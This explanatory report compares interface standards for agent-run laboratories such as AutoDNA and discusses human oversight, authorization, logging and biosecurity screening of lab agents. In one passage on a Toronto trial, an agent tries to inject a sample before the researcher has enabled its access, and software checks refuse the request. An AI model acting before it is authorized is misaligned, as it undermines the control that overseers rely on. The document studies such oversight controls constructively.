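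This is an encouraging precedent for AutoDNA, but most X-ray facilities already used the same lower-level control system, EPICS. Ophyd could build on that, while molecular biology laboratories have no such common base.

### Could agents that read manuals replace a standard?

Zou's argument assumes that custom engineering is expensive, but AutoDNA is a reason to doubt this. If an agent can write services from manuals, a second laboratory could have its own agent describe its machines and then generate new code from the original written procedure. The function names in the two laboratories would not have to match, because no code would move between them. Scientists already work this way when they follow a published method on different equipment.

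Some evidence suggests that this could work. ProtoPilot's pass rates stayed above 85 per cent on four makers' robots, although those were checks in software. A commenter under *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicted that by the end of 2026 laboratory workers who can program might set up simple translation software for their own hardware in a few weeks, for well under $4,000. That would be a large improvement, but it would still be a custom project requiring a few weeks of work from someone who knows both programming and laboratory work.

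Zhu and colleagues are more sceptical, citing Coscientist, an earlier system in which a language model planned chemical reactions and ran them in a remote laboratory. Coscientist had to read the manufacturer's documentation during the work whenever it used a new instrument, an approach they argue scales poorly and depends on the quality of the documentation. Scaling is less of a problem for AutoDNA, whose agent reads each manual once and saves the result. But AutoDNA still depends just as much on the quality of the documentation, since a saved misunderstanding would affect every later experiment.

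Even with a manual, only the maker or an engineer willing to modify the machine can make a closed instrument accept commands. A standard helps because it gives buyers something specific to demand from makers.

The description of robot positions is another gap. In a doctoral thesis at Óbuda University in Hungary, Wolf argues that robots that carry samples lack a widely accepted framework. His proposal includes such a description, meant to spare people from teaching the robot each position by hand. With an agreed format, a centrifuge maker could publish where the tubes go relative to the machine's casing. Each laboratory would then only have to measure where the casing stands.

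If 500 laboratories own the same thermal cycler and each has an agent describe it, somebody has to check 500 descriptions. At two hours each, that takes 1,000 hours, when the maker could have done the work once. A hospital would also object to generating new code at each site, because it would have to validate each program before using the results to treat patients.

Agents therefore weaken Zou's conclusion without refuting it. They make shared function names less important, since a model can easily match `set_temp` to `set_temperature`. They help much less when facts are missing, such as whether the call waits until the block is warm, what temperature would damage the tubes, or where the arm should put the tubes. A standard for agents should concentrate on those facts and on making instruments controllable at all.

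### Standards for device communication

SiLA 2 is an open standard for connecting laboratory instruments to software. Each instrument provides a structured description of its commands and the type of value each command needs. Control software can find a new instrument on the laboratory's network, list its commands, start a long operation and follow its progress. Zhu and colleagues call it the most mature open standard of its kind, with implementations from several makers.

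OPC UA is a communication standard from industrial automation, and LADS is its extension for laboratory devices. LADS adds a common model of an instrument, including its working parts, the programs it can run, its current state and its results. A control system can therefore look in the same place for the state of a centrifuge or a heater.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the SiLA 2 and LADS standards suit software whose programmers chose its commands in advance. They say SiLA 2 does not give each command a hazard rating and has no way to match a goal in ordinary language to what the instrument can do at that moment. They describe LADS as based on templates, with no way to compose a new procedure during a run.

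They are proposing their own protocol, so they have a reason to stress the gaps. The difference between software and agents may also matter less than they suggest, because a SiLA 2 description is structured text, which current language models read well. An agent could take the list of commands from SiLA 2 and the missing explanations from the manual. For AutoDNA's team, this would probably be more reliable than also extracting the commands from the manual, at least for instruments that support the standard.

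Zhu and colleagues propose the Lab Agent Protocol, which would sit above SiLA 2 and LADS. Every instrument would publish a card listing its capabilities, physical limits, calibration and typical goals in plain language. An agent would reserve the instrument before using it, and each result would include a unit and an uncertainty. For example, an agent might find a card with the phrase "measure crystal structure", then request a scan between two angles within the limits listed on the card.

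This design would fill several gaps in AutoDNA's published descriptions, but Zhu and colleagues state that nobody has implemented it. The design also lacks an agreed vocabulary for kinds of instrument, so two laboratories could label equivalent machines differently, and an agent searching for one label would miss the machine with the other. A language model might recognise that the labels are equivalent, but the system would then depend on the model's judgement again.

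### Standards for procedures and for code

Another approach standardizes the procedure and leaves each laboratory to translate it. XDL, a chemical description language from Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow, describes a synthesis as a list of reagents and steps, such as adding, heating and filtering. Separate software turns these steps into commands for a particular robot.

LabOP is a similar language for biology. *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* (Bartley, Beal and colleagues, 2023) describes software that can turn a LabOP procedure into instructions for a person or an Opentrons pipetting robot, or export it to Autoprotocol, another machine-readable format. Manual and automated work can therefore start from the same file, which is useful for comparing them.

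AutoDNA's Experiment Planner Agent also writes procedures, but in ordinary language, which is more flexible than a formal language but makes omissions harder to find. "Incubate the tubes at 37 °C" reads as complete even though it gives no time, whereas software can reject a formal step whose duration is blank. The two approaches could be combined, with an agent writing the formal version and ordinary software checking it.

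Neither XDL nor LabOP removes the need for instrument control, because somebody still has to write and maintain a translator for each kind of robot. In AutoDNA's terms, they could replace the written procedure but not the atomic services.

PyLabRobot, an open-source Python library, works closer to the machines and lets programmers use the same code with pipetting robots from different makers. Volunteers and laboratories can write the drivers without agreement among the makers. According to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), the library also tracks liquid volumes and pipette tips while a script runs.

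PyLabRobot, published in 2023, is meant for people who program robots in Python, but agents can write Python too. It may be the closest existing counterpart to AutoDNA's pipette service, and it has the advantage that other laboratories can already inspect and use it. Its main limitation for AutoDNA is that it focuses on pipetting robots and their accessories, while a DNA laboratory also needs sequencers, centrifuges and arms.

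### What the Model Hardware Standard specifies

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard resembles AutoDNA's interface most closely. Like atomic services, it combines a small set of uniform commands with plain-language descriptions for a model.

The standard has three main parts:

- **A driver.** It accepts the "read" and "write" commands and makes the device visible on the network in a standard form.
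- **A reference file.** The driver generates this from the user's notes about the machine. It covers what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.
- **Ways to send commands.** An agent can use the Model Context Protocol (Anthropic's earlier format for connecting models to software), type commands, or write a program that runs without the model.

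Anthropic's standard differs from AutoDNA mainly in that its information comes from people who know the machine, while AutoDNA's agent relies on manuals. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor writing a heavy robotic arm's speed and angle limits into the file. A maker is well placed to know such limits, and every buyer could then use the same file.

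The commands are also more general than AutoDNA's. "Write" can change any setting, so an agent has to look up the right one in the file. One maker might call the setting "block temperature" and another "target". An agent could not tell from the shared command that these are the same, though it should be able to tell from the descriptions. AutoDNA's `set_temp` is clearer, but this approach needs a separate function for each job.

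Anthropic lists many companies, at very different stages. As of August 2026, Tecan was adding support for the interface to its Fluent pipetting robots, and Automata was adding it to its laboratory automation software. MBF Bioscience was building a driver for software that runs microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories. QIAGEN had a working trial on a machine that purifies DNA and RNA, while Danaher was still exploring possible uses. These are promising signs, especially because Tecan and QIAGEN make instruments that molecular biology laboratories buy, but they don't yet make the interface an industry standard.

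Access was also still limited, since laboratories had to apply to join the preview and Anthropic planned to make the standard open source later. The format works with any company's model, and Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's science partnerships, told Fortune that Anthropic wanted to keep scientists from becoming locked in to one vendor. Whether it can prevent this depends partly on who controls future versions of the standard. Zhu and colleagues report that Anthropic has handed the Model Context Protocol to the Linux Foundation, a neutral body. Anthropic may therefore do the same with this standard.

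The early trials show that the format can work outside one laboratory. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran a pipetting robot, a plate reader, an arm and cameras through three computers with incompatible interfaces. The researchers completed dose-response experiments about three times as fast as before. But the partners mostly ran different experiments, and Anthropic does not report that anyone moved a procedure from one laboratory to another.

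| Interface | What it makes uniform | Who has to adopt it | Main intended user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDNA's atomic services | Descriptions and functions of one laboratory's instruments | That laboratory | Language models |
| SiLA 2 | Commands and messages between software and instruments | Makers, or engineers who write adapters | Conventional software |
| OPC UA LADS | The model of a device's parts, programs, states and results | Makers, or engineers who write adapters | Conventional software |
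| XDL and LabOP | Procedures | Scientists who write procedures and engineers who write translators | People and conventional software |
| PyLabRobot | Python code for pipetting robots and accessories | Programmers who write drivers | People who program |
| Model Hardware Standard | Basic commands and a description of each device | Makers or laboratories | Language models |

A laboratory could use several of these together. For example, a LabOP procedure could lead to code that calls atomic services, which send SiLA 2 commands.

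### A model that designs plates and leaves the instruments alone

A laboratory can also avoid the problem by giving the model less to control. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* described a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell machinery, without living cells. The mixture has many ingredients, and the project aimed to find a cheaper combination.

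GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures for 384-well plates. Ginkgo's own automated system pipetted and incubated the mixtures, measured their fluorescence and sent the data back. Over six rounds, the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier result.

For this, the model needed information on which designs the laboratory could run, but not a description of each machine. Software rejected any design that the machines could not carry out. A plate design is also fairly easy to move to another laboratory, because it mostly specifies what goes into each well. Another laboratory with a suitable pipetting robot could attempt it without knowing anything about Ginkgo's control software.

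The drawback is that the model can vary only what the plate design includes, while AutoDNA's agents could change a wash or send a sample to another machine. OpenAI reports that the Ginkgo project still required people to improve the protocol and handle the reagents. This division of work is sensible for a search through thousands of mixtures. It would suit AutoDNA's DNA storage run much less well, because that run needed new sequences of operations on many machines.

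Even a design that is easy to move to another laboratory may not give the same result there. OpenAI notes that most cell-free reactions produce much more protein in test tubes than in plates, probably because tubes allow better mixing and more oxygen. The team also tested only one protein in one cell-free system.

### What Google's VERID describes to agents

AutoDNA's services mainly describe what each instrument can do. VERID, which Google researchers presented in October 2026, instead gives agents a continuously updated model of what is on the workbench, including the position of each plate, the volume in each well and the number of tips left. An agent can ask for the liquid height in one well before it writes any code.

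Delley and colleagues' Python drivers use PyLabRobot and custom interfaces, and the agent receives tools for inspecting the workbench, testing a program in simulation and running it. They do not describe an agent that derives instrument functions from manuals, so VERID doesn't test AutoDNA's method of adding new instruments.

One AutoDNA experiment shows why a list of functions is not enough. The agent tried to lower all eight tips of a pipette into a trough of liquid. The tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips. Neither the pipette's manual nor the trough's would have listed this conflict, because it arises only when a laboratory uses the two together.

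Another experiment failed in a way the simulation did not catch. The agent had to halve the concentration of dyes at each step, but with the tips at the bottom of the wells, it diluted most of them only 1.4- to 1.5-fold. Over ten steps, a factor of 1.45 would give a 41-fold dilution instead of the intended 1,024-fold. A person watching the video found that dense dye was staying at the bottom and that some tips were pressing against the plastic. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixed through the full depth, which brought the dilution factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

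A call such as `pipette.mix` can hide the height of the pipette tip, which matters when a procedure moves between laboratories because a height that works in one maker's plate may fail in another's. The second laboratory would then run the same program without an error but get the wrong concentrations. A portable service has to include such details, or the second laboratory has to test them again with its own plates.

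VERID's agents can save what they learn in plain language for later runs. In one series, an agent had to identify mixtures of dyes from camera images. A later agent that inherited notes on problems such as an overexposed camera made much smaller errors on the next challenge. Such notes could also help a second laboratory. A warning about air bubbles in nearly empty wells would probably apply anywhere, but an exposure limit for one camera would be wrong for different equipment.

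Delley and colleagues write that the design lets automation "scale easily across different labs", but all three case studies used one workbench and coloured water. According to the Chinese newspaper report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, Google stresses that its system is a research prototype and that people still check the plans and supervise the robots. As with AutoDNA, the claim that it can serve other laboratories is plausible but untested.

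### How to test whether the interface can move

The direct test of whether the interface works beyond one laboratory is to run the same procedure in a second laboratory, using a thermal cycler, pipette, fluorometer and robotic arm from other manufacturers. The second laboratory's staff should not include anyone who built AutoDNA, because the builders could fix problems from memory without recording what information the interface lacked.

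The laboratory could first try the transfer by keeping the Shanghai program unchanged and writing new services with the same names for its own machines, which would test whether atomic services could work as a shared standard. Its agents could then try it again by reading the local manuals, writing their own services and generating a new program from the written procedure. This second attempt would test whether agents can make a shared standard unnecessary.

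In both cases, the researchers should record every hour people spend and every correction they make, counting the work of connecting each machine separately from the work of describing it. An engineer could connect a similar set of machines in the usual way for comparison. Without this comparison, a quick result might only mean that the chosen instruments were easy to control.

The swine fever test would be a good first procedure because the commercial kit keeps the chemistry the same. The two laboratories could split each sample, and people in the second could also test their share by hand. If the manual test worked and the automated one failed, the likely cause would be the code or the machines. If both failed, the researchers should check the reagents or the samples first.

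Eight samples would again be too few. If the automated and manual tests agreed on 60 out of 60 independent samples, the researchers could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of disagreement was below 5 per cent. They would also have to set the fluorescence threshold again for the new fluorometer, and should use separate samples of known content to set it.

DNA synthesis would be a harder test, since it depends on repeated washing, shaking and precise movement. Its yield can also drop slightly without the synthesis failing completely. If the stepwise yield fell from the preprint's 97.7 per cent to 95 per cent, the share of complete eight-base strands would fall from about 83 per cent to 66 per cent. The manual control would again help to distinguish problems with the interface from problems with the chemistry.

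The virus test takes less than an hour, so most of the cost would be the engineers' time connecting the machines. That time is also the most useful thing to measure, because Zou worries that every new laboratory will have to repeat the work.

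## Human oversight of what the instruments are asked to do

If other laboratories adopt an interface like AutoDNA's, many more people could run DNA experiments by typing a request, and somebody would have to decide which requests the machines should carry out. The checks on AutoDNA's code do not settle this, because error-free code can still run an experiment that nobody should do.

### Three questions about a command

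A laboratory can ask three questions before an instrument moves:

- Can the machine carry out the command?
- Will the command spoil the run or damage the equipment?
- Should anyone do this experiment at all?

Whether a machine can carry out a command usually depends on physical limits. In OpenAI's protein project with Ginkgo, GPT-5 tried to include as many new reagents as it could, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. A reaction normally has a fixed total volume, and water fills whatever the reagents don't. If the reagents alone exceed that volume, the recipe requires a negative amount of water, which a pipette can't dispense.

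Whether a command will spoil the run depends on what has already happened. For example, AutoDNA's simulation check caught a valid command to read fluorescence that came before the sample was in the instrument.

Even if the volumes are correct and the instruments are available, whether anyone should do the experiment still depends on what the DNA encodes, who wants it and why, and whether the laboratory can contain the result.

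AutoDNA's reported checks all concern the machines and the run. The agents compare code with the instruments' documents, test it in simulation and track which machines are free. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues describe only one filter on the procedures, which removes those that need reagents the laboratory doesn't have. A dangerous experiment would pass that filter if its reagents were in stock. The preprint does not discuss biosecurity, and press reports on the published version do not describe a screen for hazardous experiments.

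### Operational safety and biosecurity

James Zou writes in his *Nature* commentary, which Turner quotes, that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Operational safety means that the run goes as planned without damaging the equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines biosecurity mainly as preventing people from creating, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents deliberately or without authorization, and distinguishes it from biosafety, which concerns accidental exposure, release or harm during legitimate research.

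The swine fever test could go wrong in all three ways. If the thermal cycler misses its temperature, the problem is operational. If the robotic arm drops a tube of infected material and someone accidentally carries the virus out of the building on their shoes, the laboratory has a biosafety problem. If somebody uses the laboratory to obtain a virus they have no permission to handle, that is a biosecurity failure, even if every machine works correctly.

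Delley and colleagues, Google's VERID researchers, also list operational safety, human oversight and biosecurity as separate parts of one safety design. Their simulation can reject a mixture of reagents that could react dangerously or a movement that would cause a collision. These checks protect people as well as machines, but they can miss a harmful experiment whose reagents are safe to mix.

Biosafety instructions also need to be more explicit when robots do the work. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, gives the example of an instruction to "maintain sterile technique". A trained person knows that this covers cleaning surfaces, managing airflow and handling tools properly, but somebody has to turn each of these into specific actions for a robot.

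To address the biosecurity problem, Zou suggests screening proposed experiments before the laboratory conducts them. In AutoDNA, this screening would fit naturally after the Experiment Planner Agent writes the procedure and before the Program Developer Agent writes the code. In the DNA storage run, the planner worked out all 78 sequences before synthesis began, so a reviewer could have examined the whole list first.

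### How much skill the interface replaces

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing the work rather than reading about it. Turner points out that automated laboratories can reduce how much of this knowledge a user needs. In AutoDNA, the user doesn't have to pipette accurately, learn 20 manufacturers' commands or write code. That expertise comes instead from the people who built and supply the laboratory, and from the agents.

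Wu and colleagues designed the platform to serve "broader non-expert communities" and describe it as a blueprint for science as a service. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research community's roadmap, warns that when automation makes research easier for legitimate researchers, it also makes misuse easier.

A uniform interface may also remove an informal safeguard. An engineer who writes a control program for one workflow usually learns what the workflow is for and can question it. If agents write the program, a request can reach the instruments without anyone having read it.

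There is little evidence on how much a novice would gain from AutoDNA. Turner notes that its demonstrations covered only nucleic acids, not cells or animals. The published article doesn't establish that novices could do dangerous biological work, and it doesn't measure how much help they would get.

Chan and colleagues describe a randomized study in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, though those with access made modest gains in intermediate progress. Participants still had to do by hand the work that AutoDNA automates. The result is therefore reassuring about the chat models in the study but provides little evidence about a model connected to robots.

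A safer and more relevant study could use the commercial swine fever kit with harmless samples. One group of novices would run the test by hand with a chat model's help, and another would request it from AutoDNA. The difference in correct results would measure how much practical skill AutoDNA replaces for that task. It would not show the same gain for work with living organisms, which needs skills and equipment that AutoDNA has not demonstrated.

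### Why screening single commands is not enough

The call `thermal_cycler.set_temp(39)` is the same in a harmless experiment and a harmful one, as are calls that mix two liquids or move a tube. Software can reject a temperature outside the machine's range, but it can't identify a harmful experiment by checking temperatures against a list.

A reviewer who reads the whole program still cannot tell what a test detects, because that depends on the primers in the tube. The ten calls the preprint gives for a nucleic acid test could be used to detect swine fever virus or a gene in a tomato. The code specifies where the liquid goes but not what it is, so the reviewer also needs the procedure and the reagent records.

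| What a reviewer examines | Example from a nucleic acid test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One command | Heat to 39 °C | Whether the setting is within the machine's limits |
| The whole program | Ten calls in order | Missing steps, empty tubes and wrong positions |
| The procedure, sequences and reagents | Primers that match swine fever virus | What the experiment does and which materials it needs |
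| The request and the user's authorization | A veterinary laboratory testing pig samples | Whether this person has permission to do this work |

Commands that are acceptable individually can also be unsafe in combination. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives this as a reason for several layers of protection. It recommends physical safeguards that work independently of the AI planner, hazard rules that software can read, and explicit human authorization for hazardous or irreversible actions.

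A procedure is easier to screen automatically if it has a fixed structure. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that screens a structured plan for genome-writing work and issues a "passport" if the plan passes. It doesn't cover how the user's request is converted into that plan, or what the laboratory does after the passport is issued. AutoDNA would need both steps covered, since its planner writes procedures in ordinary language and its agents revise code during a run.

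After a procedure is approved, the interface could refuse any program that doesn't match it. *Safe-SDL* reports that Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote customers, authenticates its users and validates commands against authorized experiment definitions. A similar check in AutoDNA would have to distinguish changes that need new biosecurity approval from those that don't. A new DNA sequence should need it, but moving an incubation from the heater to the thermal cycler shouldn't, because that doesn't change the experiment's purpose.

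No screen will classify every request correctly, and false alarms take up reviewers' time. If a laboratory receives 5,000 harmless requests a year, a screen that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them gives a reviewer 50 cases, about one a week. At 10 per cent, the reviewer would have 500 cases and, if busy, might start approving them without much thought.

Turner argues that biosecurity tests should cover the complete system, including whether the screen detects and correctly classifies prohibited experiments before they run. A laboratory could test this safely by marking a harmless sequence as prohibited and checking that the system blocks any attempt to make it.

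### Lucks's objection and Chen's reply

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks worries that people have too little control over AutoDNA once an experiment is running. Turner quotes him telling Heidi Ledford, who reported on the study for *Nature*, that "you're not in the loop" after setting it up. He added that people can't keep track of the work and that keeping them involved is really important.

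People were in the building during AutoDNA's long run, but somebody who replaces buffer and pipette tips is not overseeing the experiment. They may not know which sequence the machines are making or have the authority to stop the run.

Haibo Chen responded to the objection by saying that such a laboratory needs its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, with more safeguards. A person would have to give explicit approval at certain points, and staff could watch and pause a running experiment. His wording suggests that not all of these measures were in place yet, though the short summary of his reply doesn't make clear which ones were missing.

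Lucks is right that someone should remain responsible, but that person can't usefully approve every command. The DNA storage run involved about one command a minute, so confirming each one would keep someone at the screen day and night for more than a week, and they would learn very little from individual requests such as moving tube 41.

Human oversight is more useful where it requires judgement. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes that scientists set the goals and limits, agents help to plan and coordinate, and instruments report evidence that software can check. People would then verify the results and make the decisions with serious consequences. For AutoDNA, a person could approve the procedure and its sequences once, and again before the agents went beyond them.

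### Authorization and logging at the interface

A University of Toronto laboratory has tried this kind of approval on a real instrument. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an agent choose measurements of samples that people had already prepared, on a machine that separates and identifies chemicals. A researcher approved the objective, the measurement method, the allowed samples and the maximum number of injections, then separately switched on the agent's access.

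From then on, each request had to pass a series of software checks. The agent's own server compared it with the approved limits. The laboratory's database confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the user's project. Finally, a service on the computer beside the instrument checked that the method was on an approved list and that the instrument was available. The agent couldn't send commands to the instrument directly.

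The agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. In one case the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled its access. After the refusal, it posted a request for the researcher to review. Most of the other cases involved duplicate requests or a busy instrument. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted nearly eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results within its limits.

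This is good evidence that a laboratory can restrict an agent without supervising every step, though Liu and colleagues tested only one instrument and one set of reactions. They state that their checks do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous, so the result is not evidence about biosecurity.

The trial exposed a weakness in the approval process too. About 20 minutes after approving the work, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approval, so the change was made directly in the database, bypassing the approval step. The change was harmless, but an approval record is useful only if it shows later changes and who authorized them.

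AutoDNA's uniform interface would suit similar controls because every instrument action is a call to an atomic service. One program could check permissions for all 20 types of machine, so labs would not have to rely on each maker's control software. Chan and colleagues recommend giving biological AI agents only the permissions they need. For example, a veterinary user's account could allow the services for a virus test but not those for DNA synthesis. They also recommend requiring human authorization before safety-critical actions and logging what the agents do.

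The same software could record every call in one format, with its time, values and result. To be useful for oversight, the record also has to include the user, the original request, the approved procedure and the person who approved it. Otherwise, an investigator could tell that the thermal cycler reached 39 °C at 2:14 a.m. but not why. Someone also has to read the logs, or set up alerts for unusual activity, while there is still time to act.

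These records matter more if outsiders can use the laboratory remotely. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* notes that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots perform it in another, and that screening before the physical work begins is still largely voluntary. It reports proposals for laboratories to verify their customers' identities and form a security consortium, modelled on self-regulation by commercial DNA synthesis companies. AutoDNA would need its own sequence screening because it makes its own DNA, which outside suppliers' screening would not cover.

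### Pausing an experiment safely

Wu and colleagues show that AutoDNA's executor pauses a program when the heater is occupied. They don't describe a control that lets a person pause a run for safety reasons. The Toronto system has an emergency stop that blocks new requests until a person releases it, but Liu and colleagues did not test it during the physical experiment.

Blocking new commands doesn't stop every process already under way. An enzyme keeps working in a tube after the robotic arm stops, and a heater may keep its last temperature. A pause button for AutoDNA therefore needs a defined action for each machine. For example, the centrifuge should slow to a stop before anyone opens it, and the refrigerator should stay on.

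*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends labelling each operation as one that a system can repeat, one whose result it can undo or remake, or one that it can't reverse. Reading fluorescence again is usually harmless, but adding reagent twice changes the sample. AutoDNA could include these labels in its atomic services and ask for human confirmation before irreversible steps that matter for safety. The labels would also help a person decide where to resume after a pause.

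When the system should stop depends on the reason for stopping. If a pipette is running low on tips, the system can finish the current wash and save the sample. If a reviewer discovers that the laboratory is making something it shouldn't, the machines should stop as soon as they safely can, even if that ruins the sample, and a biosafety officer should decide what happens to the tubes.
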